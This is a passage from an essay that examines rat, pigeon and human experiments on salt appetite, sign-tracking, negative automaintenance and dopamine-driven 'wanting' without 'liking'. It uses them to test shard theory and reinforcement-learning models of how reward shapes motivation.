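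Another group had first been given sugar water and pellets while thirsty, without having to do anything to get them. When tested thirsty, these rats pressed the lever much more than they pulled the chain. A third group had the same sessions while hungry and showed no preference in the test. Apparently, the rats had to drink sugar water while thirsty to learn that it is especially good in that state.

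When other experimenters used weaker sugar water, the rats preferred the lever without any such sessions, and Dickinson and Balleine found the same when they tried it. They suggested that weak sugar water tastes much like plain water, which the rats had drunk when thirsty all their lives. So rats can learn the lesson from an earlier experience with something similar enough.

In an early study, Balleine also noticed that a change in hunger immediately affected the last action rats took before reaching food, but had almost no effect on the action before it. The rats had to press a lever and then push open a flap to reach the food. Rats that had trained hungry and were now full still pressed the lever often but seldom opened the flap. Rats that had trained full and were now hungry pressed slowly but opened the flap often.

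The smell of food behind the flap might explain this. But a more systematic study in 1995 confirmed that experience in the new state matters more for actions further from the outcome.

### Knowing which outcome is coming

Explaining both sets of results requires knowing what a rat has stored and how its present need acts on it. The κ model describes the change in the salt lever's pull but not how the brain produces it. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, point out that κ requires the rat to have stored what the lever predicts, as well as a cached value for how bad it was. If training left only the number −1.3, nothing would mark it as a prediction of salt rather than of, say, something bitter, and the brain couldn't apply the change for salt to the right cue.

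Dayan and Berridge therefore call the evaluation "model-based", meaning that the rat looks ahead to the outcome instead of looking up a cached value. In its simplest form, for a cue followed straight away by one outcome,

value of cue in state *m* = probability of outcome × worth of outcome in state *m*

The rat knows from experience that the probability of salt following the lever is close to 1. The difficulty is how to value the salt. An ordinary planner would take the value from memory, and all of these rats' memories of intense saltiness were bad. Predicting the salt correctly would only have made such a planner avoid the lever more confidently.

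The rats must have had some way to value salt in a state they had never been in. Dayan and Berridge suggest Pavlov's idea of stimulus substitution as one possibility, in which a cue comes to activate some of the same sensory regions as the outcome. If the lever partly activates the brain's response to a salty taste, the circuits that make real salt attractive in a state of need could also act on the lever. The rat wouldn't have to remember or calculate what salt is worth. Stimulus substitution would also explain why most of the rats licked their lips or paws near the end of the lever's presentation, before any salt had come.

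These circuits probably lie deep in the brain. Wirsig and Grill (1982) found that rats without a neocortex, the outer layer that supports much of an animal's flexible planning, could still use what they had learned about salt when they came to need it. Dayan and Berridge say that a complete algorithm for the mechanism is still missing. *Context-driven Salt Seeking Test (Rats)* (2018), a laboratory protocol, says that the circuits that lead an animal to seek salt in a new state of need are mostly unclear, apart from a role for the ventral pallidum.

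Dayan and Berridge also try to explain why cues sometimes keep their pull after the outcome has lost its value, as happened in many of the devaluation experiments on transfer. They suggest that long training may make the predicted outcome less specific, so that a cue for watermelon comes to predict only something like "juicy, pleasant food". Making the rat ill after it eats watermelon would then do little to weaken the cue's pull. This is plausible, but it lets the model-based account fit the results whether or not the cue's pull changes, so testing it would require an independent measure of how precise the rat's prediction is.

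### Why pressing might need a taste

Dayan and Berridge discuss two explanations for the rat's behavior with the sugar-water lever. Dickinson and Balleine hold that a rat bases a deliberate action on the remembered worth of its outcome, and can update this memory only by experiencing the outcome again. Daw, Niv and Dayan instead propose that the rat's planning system can estimate what sugar water is worth to a thirsty animal, but that the estimate is uncertain because the state is new. Old habits don't have this uncertainty, so they control the lever pressing until a taste removes it. A prediction that follows directly from a cue might be less uncertain, because the rat doesn't also have to estimate whether its action will work.

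Some evidence suggests that the two cases involve different mechanisms. A cue's pull depends on dopamine, but rats can learn an outcome's new value by tasting it even while a drug blocks their dopamine receptors.

Byrnes offers another explanation, in which the important difference is how soon the outcome will come. He divides the brain into a part that learns and a mostly inborn part, the hypothalamus and brainstem. The learning part includes many small predictors, each of which learns to predict one bodily reaction, such as salivating or feeling sick. It also includes a much larger predictor of valence, his term for how good or bad the present thought is. The inborn part receives these predictions along with signals about the state of the body.

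In the salt experiment, the lever caused one of the small predictors to anticipate a salty taste. Byrnes proposes that the inborn part contains a rule which makes an expected salty taste good whenever the body lacks salt. Learning supplied the expectation, and the genes supplied the rule. We can write a simple version by replacing the useless weight *u* in the earlier formula:

*V* = *w*·*c* + *g*·*s*·*d*

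Here *s* is the learned prediction of a salty taste and *g* is a genetically fixed connection. In the normal state, *d* is 0 and the lever's value is −1.3. If *g* is 3, the value rises to −1.3 + 3 = 1.7 as soon as the need arises, and returns to −1.3 when the need has gone. The other two levers keep their values because neither predicts a salty taste, so *s* is 0 for both. The rat can learn *s* without ever having needed salt, because salt water tastes salty whether or not the rat needs it.

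Byrnes thinks that these small predictors work only over very short intervals, while the predictor of valence can predict much further ahead. For example, someone may spell-check a job application to win over a person they are in love with, but the spell-check won't make their heart race. In the salt experiment, the squirt came the instant the lever withdrew. A rat that pressed for sugar water still had to walk to the drink and open a flap, so the small predictors didn't respond when it looked at the lever. That left the predictor of valence, which learns from experience, and the rat had never had sugar water while thirsty.

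Dickinson once had a similar experience. He ate watermelon on holiday in Sicily, drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and set out to buy more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he was close enough to see the fruit on the stalls, and when he put some in his mouth he gagged.

A 1983 experiment seems at first to count against Byrnes. Dickinson and a colleague trained rats with salt water behind one door and plain water behind another. For some rats, pressing a lever opened the salt-water door, and the plain-water door opened by itself. For the rest, the doors were swapped. When the rats were later short of salt, those that had tasted more salt during training pressed more, although the drink was some distance from the lever.

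But rats whose presses had only ever brought plain water pressed as often as those whose presses had brought salt, so the need had not made pressing attractive as a way to get salt. Byrnes suggests that being in the cage was enough to make the rats anticipate salt, and that this encouraged whatever they were thinking of doing. If so, the extra pressing resembles general transfer.

Byrnes's explanation is the most specific of the three and accounts for the flap directly. It also fits evidence that Dayan and Berridge cite from other experiments, in which the pull of cues paired directly with food changed as soon as the food lost its value, while the pull of cues learned through another cue changed less. But Byrnes acknowledges that the two main experiments differ in more than distance. One used salt and the other sugar water, and only one involved a useful action. A good test would keep the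 salt and the injections, and vary the gap between the lever and the squirt. If he is right, a longer gap should make the lever less attractive when it first appears during salt need, even in rats that have clearly learned to expect the salt.

His disagreement with Dayan and Berridge is more about words than about what happened. He objects to calling an inborn rule a "model", a term he would reserve for what the cortex learns about the world. They all agree that the rat learned to expect a salty taste and that its current need determined the value of that expectation.

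### Had the rats really never needed salt?

All of this assumes that the rats had never needed salt before, and Byrnes himself doubts whether anyone can be sure of that. The rats may occasionally have been slightly short of sodium, and their ordinary food presumably tasted faintly of salt. They could have learned then that salty food is better when they need salt, and applied that lesson later, when both the taste and the need were much stronger.

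The rats wouldn't need much learning if they could extrapolate. Suppose a need of 0.1 had made salty food 0.2 better. A learner that extrapolated linearly would expect a full need of 1 to make it 2 better, which would raise the lever's value from −1.3 to 0.7.

Byrnes doesn't think this is what happened, and the sugar-water experiments give a reason to agree with him. Those rats had often drunk water when thirsty, and what they learned carried over to weak sugar water but not to strong. If learning about water doesn't carry over to strong sugar water, it would be odd if learning about faintly salty pellets carried over to Dead Sea water. A better way to check would be to give some young rats several mild bouts of salt need with lightly salted food, keep others well supplied with salt, and compare how the two groups first respond to the lever.

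### Algorithms that revalue at once

A learner doesn't need to plan in order to pass the salt test. Millidge and colleagues proposed in 2024 that it could keep a separate value estimate for each type of reward and combine them according to its present needs. For the salt and sugar levers, this would be

*V* = *m*(salt) · *V*(salt) + *m*(sugar) · *V*(sugar)

Each estimate is updated from its own prediction error, like an ordinary cached value, but it tracks how much of that reward is coming rather than how good the reward is. After training, the salt lever has a *V*(salt) of 1 and a *V*(sugar) of 0. The multiplier *m*(salt) might be −1.3 in the normal state and 1 in salt need. The salt lever's overall value then goes from −1.3 to 1 when the state changes, with no new learning, and the sugar lever's value stays the same.

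The successor representation, which Dayan introduced in 1993, works in a similar way. It stores how often each situation tends to follow the present one, and multiplies this by what those situations are worth now. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning in the basal ganglia* applies a related idea to the basal ganglia, a group of brain regions that includes the striatum. In its model, the body's state changes how useful a reward is, which influences the choice of action. Salt appetite is one of its examples.

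These methods solve the salt problem, but they also predict that an action's value will change before the animal has tasted the outcome in its new state. If an action comes one step before the salt lever and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9, the action has a *V*(salt) of 0.9, so its value also becomes positive as soon as the need arises. A thirsty rat with such estimates should have preferred the lever for sugar water without first tasting any while thirsty. The table compares what each kind of learner should do before it has tasted the outcome in a new state.

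| | Cue just before the outcome | Action some steps earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Single cached value | No change | No change |
| Planner that remembers what outcomes were worth | No change | No change |
| κ on the imminent reward only | Changes at once | No change |
| Separate estimate for each type of reward | Changes at once | Changes at once |
| Byrnes's inborn rules and short-range predictors | Changes at once | Little change |
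| Rats | Changed at once for salt | Often no change until they had tasted the outcome |

A brain could use separate estimates for cues and something else for deliberate actions, so the bottom right-hand entry doesn't rule out separate estimates. The algorithms that pass the salt test all need a built-in rule that a lack of sodium makes salt more valuable, because the learner has no data to learn this from. Programmers supply that rule in a computer, and natural selection presumably built it into rats.

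Salt may be a special case. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* describes it as the only known food that can either punish or reward an animal depending on the state of its body. A lack of salt can be fatal, and a rat that had to learn by trial and error to seek it might die before it learned. We can't assume that every human motive has a similar inborn rule behind it.

### Hunger as part of a shard's context

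Shard theory can treat a bodily need as one of the inputs that activate a shard, with an effect that depends on past reward. The sugar-water experiments fit this well, since thirst did not affect the rats' preference until they had drunk sugar water while thirsty.

But the rats learned this in sessions without a lever, so those sessions can't have strengthened a tendency to press one when thirsty. The rats had to learn that sugar water was good when they were thirsty, learn separately that pressing the lever brought sugar water, and then combine the two. A shard that bids for plans with a predicted outcome could do this, but a simple reflex couldn't. In this respect the experiment supports Pope and Turner's more ambitious account, in which shards draw on a world model.

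The salt experiment fits less well. The lever and its sound were the same as in training, so whatever the rats had learned about retreating from them should still have been active. Salt need was an additional input, but its effect couldn't have come from reinforcement, because *u* stayed at 0. The small policy from the juice example has the same problem. With a weight of −1.3, a rat would approach the salt lever with probability 0.21, and a need it had never experienced would leave that probability unchanged.

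Adding the inborn connection solves this problem. If the policy receives the extra term *g*·*s*·*d*, with *g* again at 3, the probability of approach rises from 0.21 to 0.85 as soon as the rat needs salt. A defender of shard theory could accept this and say that most influences on a decision still come from shards. But adding the term would substantially change the theory as Pope and Turner wrote it. In their juice story, the inborn circuit acts only through later learning, whereas in the salt experiment an inborn circuit seems to have changed what the rats did before they had tasted anything.

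The original account might still hold if the rat glanced at the lever, the inborn circuit produced a reward, and the reward strengthened approaching the lever within those few seconds. The learning would have to be very fast, and the circuit would have to respond to the lever as a predictor of salt in the new state, which is what the theory has to explain.

### What the genome can reach

Pope and Turner argue that genes work mainly through crude reward circuits because the genome can't encode in advance where each brain will store its learned concepts.

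These rats approached a particular metal lever the first time they were short of salt, though they had never been rewarded for doing so and no gene could have specified that lever. On Byrnes's account, this was possible because the genome only had to connect the signal for salt need to the output of a predictor of salty taste, without having to locate the rat's concept of the lever. The predictor's output can be in the same place in every brain, while learning determines which sights, sounds and thoughts activate it.

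The conclusion therefore does not follow, even if the argument about location is right. Genes that cannot pick out a learned concept directly may still control how much it is worth in a given state, as long as the concept has come to predict something that an inborn circuit can detect. Taste is an easy case, because the tongue provides much the same signal in every rat.

The concept of a friend is a much harder case. Byrnes's framework allows for hundreds of predicted bodily reactions, including a racing heart and blushing, and some of these could connect inborn social needs to the people we know. We can't tell from the salt experiments whether such connections exist. To find out, someone would have to identify an inborn social signal and show that when a subject enters a new bodily state, a familiar companion's appeal changes before the two meet again.

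## When the cue itself is approached, even at a cost

The rats in the salt experiment gained nothing by nibbling the sugar lever. Approaching and handling the cue like this is called sign-tracking. Other animals given the same cue and food go to where the food will arrive, which is called goal-tracking. The bakery customer would be sign-tracking if they stopped at the vent the smell comes from instead of going to the counter.

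Sign-tracking is a good test of whether rewarded actions are enough to explain a learned attraction, because the animal gets the reward whether or not it approaches the cue. Experimenters can make the test harder by withholding the food when the animal approaches.

### Same lever, same food

In *A selective role for dopamine in stimulus–reward learning* (2011), Flagel, Clark and colleagues put a lit lever into a rat's box for eight seconds, withdrew it, and dropped a banana-flavoured pellet into a tray beside it. They did this 25 times a session, and the rat got the pellet whatever it did.

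They used two lines of rats, one bred for high activity in an unfamiliar place and the other for low activity. The active rats learned to run to the lever and handle it, whereas the less active rats learned to put their heads into the tray while the lever was out, before the pellet arrived. The two groups, of ten rats each, learned at about the same rate. Rats that got levers and pellets at unrelated times learned neither response.

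Both groups had evidently learned that the lever predicted food. To test whether they also wanted to see the lever, the experimenters moved it to the middle of the wall, between two holes. A nose poke into one hole brought the lever out for two seconds, without food, and a poke into the other did nothing. Both groups preferred the hole that produced the lever, but the earlier pairings with food had increased the active rats' pokes more. Because the lever had been moved, its appeal can't have depended only on its old location.

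This is hard to explain if a cue's pull is simply the reward it predicts, because the cue predicted the reward equally well for both groups. It is also hard to explain with a simple version of shard theory, in which the same rewards in the same context should build the same influence. Pope and Turner could answer that the two lines of rats did and noticed different things from the beginning, so reward strengthened different computations. That may be true, but it makes the rats' inborn differences as important as their rewards.

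### Dopamine and the two responses

Flagel and colleagues also measured dopamine in the core of the nucleus accumbens over six days of training. In the sign-trackers, the dopamine response to the lever grew and the response to the pellet shrank, as we would expect of a prediction error. In the goal-trackers, the response to the pellet persisted, and the response to the lever grew no more than in rats for which the lever and pellet were not paired. If dopamine reflected only how well the lever predicted food, it should have changed in the same way in both groups.

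Each group in this part of the study had only five rats, and lines bred for one trait may differ in many others. But the same two dopamine patterns appeared in ordinary rats, six of them sign-trackers and five goal-trackers.

The experimenters blocked dopamine receptors with the drug flupenthixol during the first seven sessions, which suppressed both responses. In the eighth session, without the drug, the quiet rats went to the tray as readily as rats that had never been drugged. The active rats didn't approach the lever, and they hadn't learned to go to the tray instead.

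The drug had largely kept the quiet rats from going to the tray while the lever was out, so the pellets had little of that behaviour to strengthen. To recover once the drug had gone, the rats must have learned what the lever predicted and used that knowledge. A learner that only strengthens the actions it has taken couldn't do this.

Flagel and colleagues concluded that learning to sign-track requires dopamine but learning to goal-track doesn't. The claim about goal-tracking now looks too strong. *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes in the acquisition of Pavlovian sign-tracking* describes experiments in which a lever produced sign-tracking and a click produced goal-tracking. Rats needed D1 dopamine receptors to learn either response, whereas blocking D2 receptors impaired only the learning of sign-tracking.

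### A model that values things as well as situations

Lesaint, Sigaud and colleagues (2014), in *Modelling Individual Differences in the Form of Pavlovian Conditioned Approach Responses*, built a learner that can become either kind of rat. It combines two systems. One looks ahead, using a model of the task to work out which action leads to food most directly. The other stores a cached value for each thing in the box, such as the lever or the tray, and favours actions directed at things with high values. The score of an action is

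score = (1 − ω) · *A* + ω · *V*

The look-ahead system computes *A*, which is 0 for the best action and negative for any other. *V* is the cached value of the thing the action is directed at. The weight ω, between 0 and 1, sets how much the cached values count. The learner usually chooses the action with the highest score.

The lever acquires a higher value than the tray, although the food arrives in the tray, because the lever appears only when food is coming. The tray is always there and usually empty, and its value falls whenever the rat checks it between trials and finds nothing. Suppose the lever has a value of 0.9 and the tray 0.3, and that going to the lever is a detour with an *A* of −0.2.

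| | Go to the tray | Go to the lever |
|---|---|---|
| Look-ahead system, *A* | 0 | −0.2 |
| Cached value of the thing, *V* | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Score when ω is 0.1 | 0.03 | −0.09 |
| Score when ω is 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

A rat with a small ω goes to the tray, and a rat with a larger ω goes to the lever. An ordinary learner without a look-ahead system wouldn't produce this difference, because it stores values for whole situations, such as "lever out, standing by the tray". With enough experience, it favours the tray as the shortest way to the food, just as the look-ahead system does. Lesaint and colleagues mixed the two, and every mixture favoured goal-tracking.

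The model also reproduces the dopamine recordings. A simulated sign-tracker attends to the lever, which food always follows, so its prediction error moves from the food to the lever. A simulated goal-tracker attends to the tray, whose value keeps falling between trials, so the food is always a little better than expected. Weakening the prediction errors, as flupenthixol presumably does, stops the learner from acquiring values for things but leaves the look-ahead system intact.

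If this is right, shorter waits between trials should produce more goal-tracking, because the rat has less time to find the tray empty. Earlier experiments had found less sign-tracking with shorter waits. *Learning what to approach* (Eshel and Steinberg, 2018) discusses a later study by Lee and colleagues, in which a simple change to the task altered both the animals' strategy and their dopamine release. Both results suggest that sign-tracking depends on the task as well as the type of rat.

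*Dual Reward Prediction Components Yield Pavlovian Sign- and Goal-Tracking* describes another model that reproduces both types of rat. It splits the prediction of reward into one part for the cue and another for the place where the food arrives, so the success of Lesaint's model doesn't establish that rats combine a planner with cached values. Lesaint's model also can't explain the salt lever, or why a dopamine blocker injected into the nucleus accumbens reduces sign-tracking from the first trial, because its cached values change only through learning.

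### Can free food reinforce an approach?

*Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* describes a 1968 experiment in which Brown and Jenkins lit a key before delivering grain, without requiring a peck. Of their 70 pigeons, 68 pecked the key at least once in 160 trials, most of them for the first time between trials 20 and 40. A single peck is weak evidence, but birds in control groups, for which the light didn't come before the grain, did not reliably peck. The experiment made it pressing to ask whether sign-tracking might be an accident of reinforcement, in which a pigeon happens to peck a lit key, grain arrives, and the grain strengthens pecking although the peck didn't produce it.

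We can use the policy gradient to check whether such accidents could add up. Let *w* be a weight (the logit) that sets the probability of approach, *p* = sigmoid(*w*). A rewarded approach changes *w* by α·*r*·(1 − *p*), as in the example of the baby and the juice. A reward after staying away changes *w* by −α·*r*·*p*, a case the earlier example didn't need because the baby got juice only by reaching.

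If the same reward comes either way and α is 1, the average change is

*p* · *r* · (1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*) · *r* · (−*p*) = 0

The same holds for any number of actions. The expected update is *r* · E[∇ log π] = 0, where π is the policy and ∇ log π is the direction that makes the chosen action more likely. It is zero because the probabilities must add up to 1, so making one action more likely makes the rest less likely.

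Even with an average of zero, a bird that happened to peck just before the first few deliveries of grain would become more likely to peck again. But if the birds start with a 5 per cent chance of pecking, the grain follows something else on 95 per cent of trials and lowers the weight slightly. Most birds should therefore drift towards pecking even less, and luck could make only a few of the flock peck often.

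Now suppose that approach cancels the reward, while staying away brings a reward of 1. The average change becomes

*p* · 0 · (1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*) · 1 · (−*p*) = −*p*(1 − *p*)

When the probability of approach is 0.5, this is −0.25, and one average step lowers the probability to about 0.44. The change stays negative until the learner has almost stopped approaching. Many algorithms subtract an expected reward from the actual one, which makes the updates less erratic but doesn't change their average.

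### Pigeons that pecked away their food

In 1969, Williams and Williams lit a key before giving pigeons grain, but if a pigeon pecked the key, the light went off and no grain came. Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi (2014), in *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons*, report that most of the birds kept pecking, though less than when pecking had no effect on the grain, and lost a substantial number of rewards. Only one bird collected more than 90 per cent of its grain.

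All but three of the birds had no earlier training with the key lights, and their pecking had to develop while it was already losing them food. This counts against one defense of the policy gradient, which is that the birds started with a strong tendency to peck and so would unlearn it slowly. A learner that pecks with probability 0.99 rarely gets a reward, so it has little to learn from. With α at 1, it would take about 110 trials to return to even odds.

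In *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, Schwartz and Williams gave the same pigeons two kinds of trial. When the key was red, a peck cancelled the grain. When it was white, pecking made no difference, and grain came as often as the bird had been earning it on red trials. The penalty affected the birds' pecking but didn't eliminate it.

Williams and Williams also lit a second key at the same time as the first, and the birds could peck this one without losing anything. Most pecks moved to the harmless key, and when the experimenters swapped the two keys' roles without warning, the birds soon switched. So the birds could learn which key to avoid, but still found it hard to stop pecking altogether. They rarely pecked a harmless key that stayed lit even between trials when one of the other keys was available.

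The model of the two kinds of rat offers a simple explanation of this behaviour. The key's cached value rises when the bird refrains from pecking and grain follows the light, and falls when the bird pecks and gets no grain. If grain is worth 1, the value settles near the proportion of trials on which the bird refrains. If we assume for simplicity that the bird pecks with a probability equal to this value, it would end up pecking on half the trials and losing half its grain, because each time it holds back, the key becomes attractive again. In the full simulation, the bird also lost almost half its grain.

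This result depends on an assumption Lesaint and colleagues added for the pigeons, that the key's value favours pecking it but not standing by it without pecking. They base this on evidence that people and animals are biased towards acting rather than holding back. Without some such bias, the key's value might equally favour sitting and looking at it.

The evidence for persistence is also mixed. Sanabria and colleagues later found in a similar experiment that pecking fell to about the level expected if the light no longer predicted food. Lesaint and colleagues suggest that Sanabria's birds were mostly goal-trackers, and they can reproduce both results by changing little more than ω. But they chose ω by hand to fit each study, and the procedures also differed, since Sanabria's key stayed lit after a peck. Testing their suggestion would require classifying the birds before introducing the penalty.

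Species may also differ. In *Automaintenance in guinea pigs* (Poling and Poling, 1978), guinea pigs touched a lever much less when touching it cancelled the food it predicted. *Biased Choice and Incentive Salience* (Le Pelley, Watson and Wiers, 2024) cites an experiment by Chang and Smith (2016) as evidence that rats continue to sign-track under the same rule. The result could depend on what the experimenter counts as a touch. If the lever has to move, a rat can sniff it without losing food and may be just as attracted to it as before.

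### Pecks that look like eating

Pigeons may peck partly because pecking is how they eat. Schwartz and Williams (1972), in *Two Different Kinds Of Key Peck In The Pigeon*, found that rewarding some pecks and not others changed how often the birds made long pecks, but not how often they made short ones. They proposed that short pecks belong to the bird's normal feeding pattern and that food promotes them directly, whatever the pecks achieve.

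*Maintenance Of Keypecking In Pigeons By A Food Avoidance* (1973) compared food with electric shock. One key colour signalled food and another signalled shock, and pecking the key prevented whichever was coming. The pigeons pecked when the colour signalled food, even though this lost them the food, but they didn't peck to prevent the shock. Their behaviour followed from what the key predicted, and was the opposite of what the consequences of pecking should have taught them.

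These findings suggest that a cue for food becomes a little like food, but not all reliable cues attract the same feeding movements. *Quantifying Individual Variation in the Propensity to Attribute Incentive Salience* points out that sign-tracking also depends on the kind of cue, the reward and the animal's bodily needs. For instance, rats generally don't approach a sound that predicts food and go to the food tray instead.

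Uncertainty about the reward can also make a cue more attractive. According to Heck, Quertemont and Anselme (2026), in *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty*, rats respond more strongly to a cue that is only sometimes followed by food than to one that always is. An animal whose pecks at the key sometimes cancel its food makes the food irregular, which might help keep the key attractive. If the cue's attraction depended on a cached value, the cue should instead become less attractive when food comes less often, because that value would fall.

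### Looking at the wrong circle

People can lose money much as the pigeons lost grain. Le Pelley and colleagues describe an experiment from 2015 in which people had to look quickly at a diamond among several circles. One circle was coloured, and its colour signalled whether the trial was worth 10 cents or 1 cent. Participants who looked at the coloured circle lost the money for that trial.

The best strategy was to ignore the colours, but people often looked at the coloured circle, and more often when it signalled 10 cents. The experimenters varied which colour went with which amount from person to person, so the difference can't have come from one colour being more striking.

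At even odds, the expected update is −0.25 times the reward at stake, which is −0.25 for the 1-cent colour and −2.5 for the 10-cent colour. The result is especially surprising because someone who learned only from the consequences of looking should have stopped looking at the 10-cent colour first. Curiosity about the amount doesn't obviously explain the difference either, since people could tell from either colour how much was at stake.

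A glance may be over before the person can stop it, so this isn't strong evidence that people would knowingly walk up to a cue when doing so leaves them worse off. Heck and colleagues describe a human experiment that is closer to the ones with rats. A picture at the top of a screen predicts that a coin will appear elsewhere on it. Some people look longer at the picture, and others at the place where the coin will appear.

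### When value spreads to nearby places

An ordinary reinforcement learner might also approach a cue if it generalized from one place to another. In Flagel's box the lever was next to the tray. A learner that found food in the tray could assign a higher value to everything near the tray, and a rat that headed for that part of the box would often end up at the lever.

Suppose that each time the learner updates the value of the tray from experience, the value of the lever's position changes by half as much, and vice versa. With a learning rate of 0.2, the first pellet raises the value of the tray from 0 to 0.2 and the value of the lever's position from 0 to 0.1. The value of the far wall stays at 0, so the learner now prefers the lever's position to the far wall, although it has never found food at the lever.

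This could explain why animals first approach a cue, but it has trouble explaining why they continue when doing so loses them food. Each visit to the lever now ends without a pellet and lowers the value of that position, while each visit to the tray raises the tray's value. If the learner keeps visiting both, the values end at 0 for the lever's position and 1 for the tray. Even strong generalization only delays this, as long as the learner can tell the two places apart.

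Animals can make such distinctions. Williams and Williams's pigeons learned to peck a key that had no effect on the food rather than one that cancelled it, and they reversed their choice when the keys' functions were swapped. Spreading values also give the tray a higher value than the lever from the first pellet onward, so they don't explain why a sign-tracker goes to the lever instead of the tray.

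A more elaborate learner might never tell the two places apart if it had too little memory or stopped exploring too soon. We can't rule this out for every animal and task. But the learner would have to confuse approaching the cue with approaching the food while still distinguishing one key from another. That makes this explanation less attractive than a value attached to the cue.

### Does a juice shard aim at juice?

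A learned motivation can attach to more than one thing in the same situation. A sign-tracker is drawn to the lever and will work to see it even when no food follows. A goal-tracker may be drawn to the tray itself because food has come there before, or may go there because it expects a pellet. Flagel's drug experiment favours the second explanation, but doesn't show that the rats would stop going to the tray if the pellet lost its appeal.

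Lowering the food's value should help distinguish motivation aimed at the food from motivation aimed at the cue. Heck and colleagues report that sign-trackers keep approaching the lever when the food becomes less palatable, while goal-trackers adjust more readily. Another laboratory has disputed this difference, according to *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model*. The salt experiment suggests that an animal's attraction to a cue can still depend on what the cue predicts.

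Shard theory can accommodate some of this. When a pigeon looks at the key without pecking and then gets grain, credit assignment could strengthen its interest in the key, and this interest could later lead to a peck. A similar rule uses reward to update the key's cached value. But Pope and Turner would then have to accept that reward can strengthen an attraction to an object even when acting on that attraction prevents the reward. We wouldn't expect this from their story of the baby, in which reward strengthens the computations that led to a sip.

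It also leaves open what the baby's shard is aimed at. Reaching for the pouch is how she gets the juice, so a shard aimed at either one would produce the same behaviour. Turner's argument that she needn't be pursuing reward doesn't settle this, because her brain represented both the pouch and the juice when the reward came. To tell the two possibilities apart, we would have to give her a pouch that disappears when she reaches for it, and juice from somewhere else if she waits. If she understood this and still kept reaching, at least part of her juice shard would be aimed at the pouch.

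## 'Wanting' without pleasure or approval

A pigeon that pecks a lit key and so loses its grain is evidently drawn to the key, but we can't tell from the pecking whether the bird enjoys anything about it. Under both incentive salience and shard theory, an animal can pursue something it doesn't enjoy. To check whether this happens, we need a measure of enjoyment that doesn't depend on how hard the animal works.

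### Enjoying sugar without seeking it

The facial reactions that Wyvell and Berridge counted in their amphetamine experiment are one such measure. Babies, apes and monkeys make similar faces, licking their lips at sweet tastes and gaping at bitter ones. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024), Terry Robinson and Berridge recall that they too once believed dopamine produced pleasure. If it did, a drug that blocks dopamine receptors should have made rats lick their lips less at sugar, but it didn't.

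The dopamine-depleted rats that still reacted normally to tastes never ate or drank on their own. Their facial reactions could still change, so they weren't just fixed reflexes. After the experimenters taught them an aversion to a sweet taste, the rats gaped when they tasted it. A drug that makes food tastier without acting on dopamine increased their 'liking' of another sweet taste.

Later evidence from people supports this. Parkinson's disease depletes dopamine, yet patients, even those who were apathetic about rewards, gave milkshakes normal ratings. According to Berridge, drugs and diets that lowered dopamine reduced how much people wanted a food or drug, but not how much they said they liked it.

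Raising dopamine has the opposite effect on pursuit. In *Hyperdopaminergic Mutant Mice Have Higher “Wanting” But Not “Liking” for Sweet Rewards*, Peciña, Cagniard and colleagues (2003) studied mice with only a tenth of the usual amount of the protein that clears away released dopamine, which left them with 70 per cent more dopamine in their synapses, the gaps between neurons. These mice ate and drank more than ordinary mice. In a runway with a sweet reward at the end, they set off sooner, paused less often and were harder to distract. But they made no more 'liking' faces than ordinary mice when given sucrose.

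The mutant mice also learned the runway in fewer trials, so they may have run faster because they had learned better. *Dopamine scales performance in the absence of new learning* (2006) addresses this problem. The experimenters trained mice first and only then reduced the protein that clears dopamine. The mice worked harder at what they had already learned.

*Dopamine in the Brain* describes the reverse case, mice that couldn't make dopamine. When given caffeine just before training, they could learn which arm of a maze held food, but they showed this only after a drug had restored their dopamine. Until then, they had learned about the reward but lacked the motivation to act on it.

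*Putting desire on a budget* reports that changing dopamine doesn't affect which food animals prefer when neither takes effort to get, but does affect how hard they will work for the better one. So the mutant mice may have minded the running less, rather than being more attracted to the sweet reward. This would still separate pursuit from pleasure, but it would make 'wanting' a poor name for what dopamine adds.

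### Drawn to a rod that shocks

Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020) ran a more extreme experiment, reported in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*. They made neurons in rats' central amygdala respond to light, then put each rat in a box with an electrified rod sticking out of the wall. Whenever the rat came within 2 centimetres of the rod, a laser activated the neurons.

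Control rats, whose neurons didn't respond to the laser, touched the rod once or twice and then stayed as far away as they could. Many kicked bedding at it, as rats do to bury a threat. The other rats touched the rod five times on the first day, seven on the second and eight on the third, and got a shock each time. Some chewed it and took shocks on the tongue. When the experimenters put a large block in the way, all five rats in that test climbed over it to reach the rod. Rats also poked their noses into a hole in a different box to hear a sound that had accompanied the shocks.

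The shocks still seemed to hurt, because the rats flinched as much as the control rats did. A flinch is a cruder measure than a facial reaction to taste, since it is a poor guide to how bad the shock felt. But when the experimenters left the laser off, the rats also lost most of their interest in the rod, and some began to bury it.

Two findings count against the idea that the laser itself felt good and the rats put up with the shocks to get it. First, the laser didn't attract them to a wooden block or to a nearly identical rod without electricity. Second, Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, repeated the experiment and also let the rats switch on the laser alone by poking into a hole or touching a spout. About 40 per cent of the rats never worked for the laser alone, but they had still taken around 14 shocks a day from the rod, compared with about 17 among the rats that did.

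That difference could be due to chance, but it was in the same direction in both groups that Nguyen and Berridge compared. It was also larger on a later day, when the rats that ignored the laser took 9 or 10 shocks and the others took more than 15. The laser's own appeal probably contributed to the attraction, but it can't easily explain all of it.

The stimulation could also make rats single-minded about ordinary rewards. Warlow and colleagues let some rats choose between sucrose and cocaine. When the laser came with one of them, rats chose that reward 87 per cent of the time, whereas control rats chose each about equally. A greater willingness to work can't explain this, because either reward took a single nose poke.

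Shard theory has trouble explaining why the rats kept touching the rod. A shard that grew out of touching it should have weakened with each shock, unless the laser produced a reinforcement signal that outweighed the pain. That may have happened in the rats that worked for the laser. In the others, the same signal should also have strengthened nose pokes for the laser, but it didn't.

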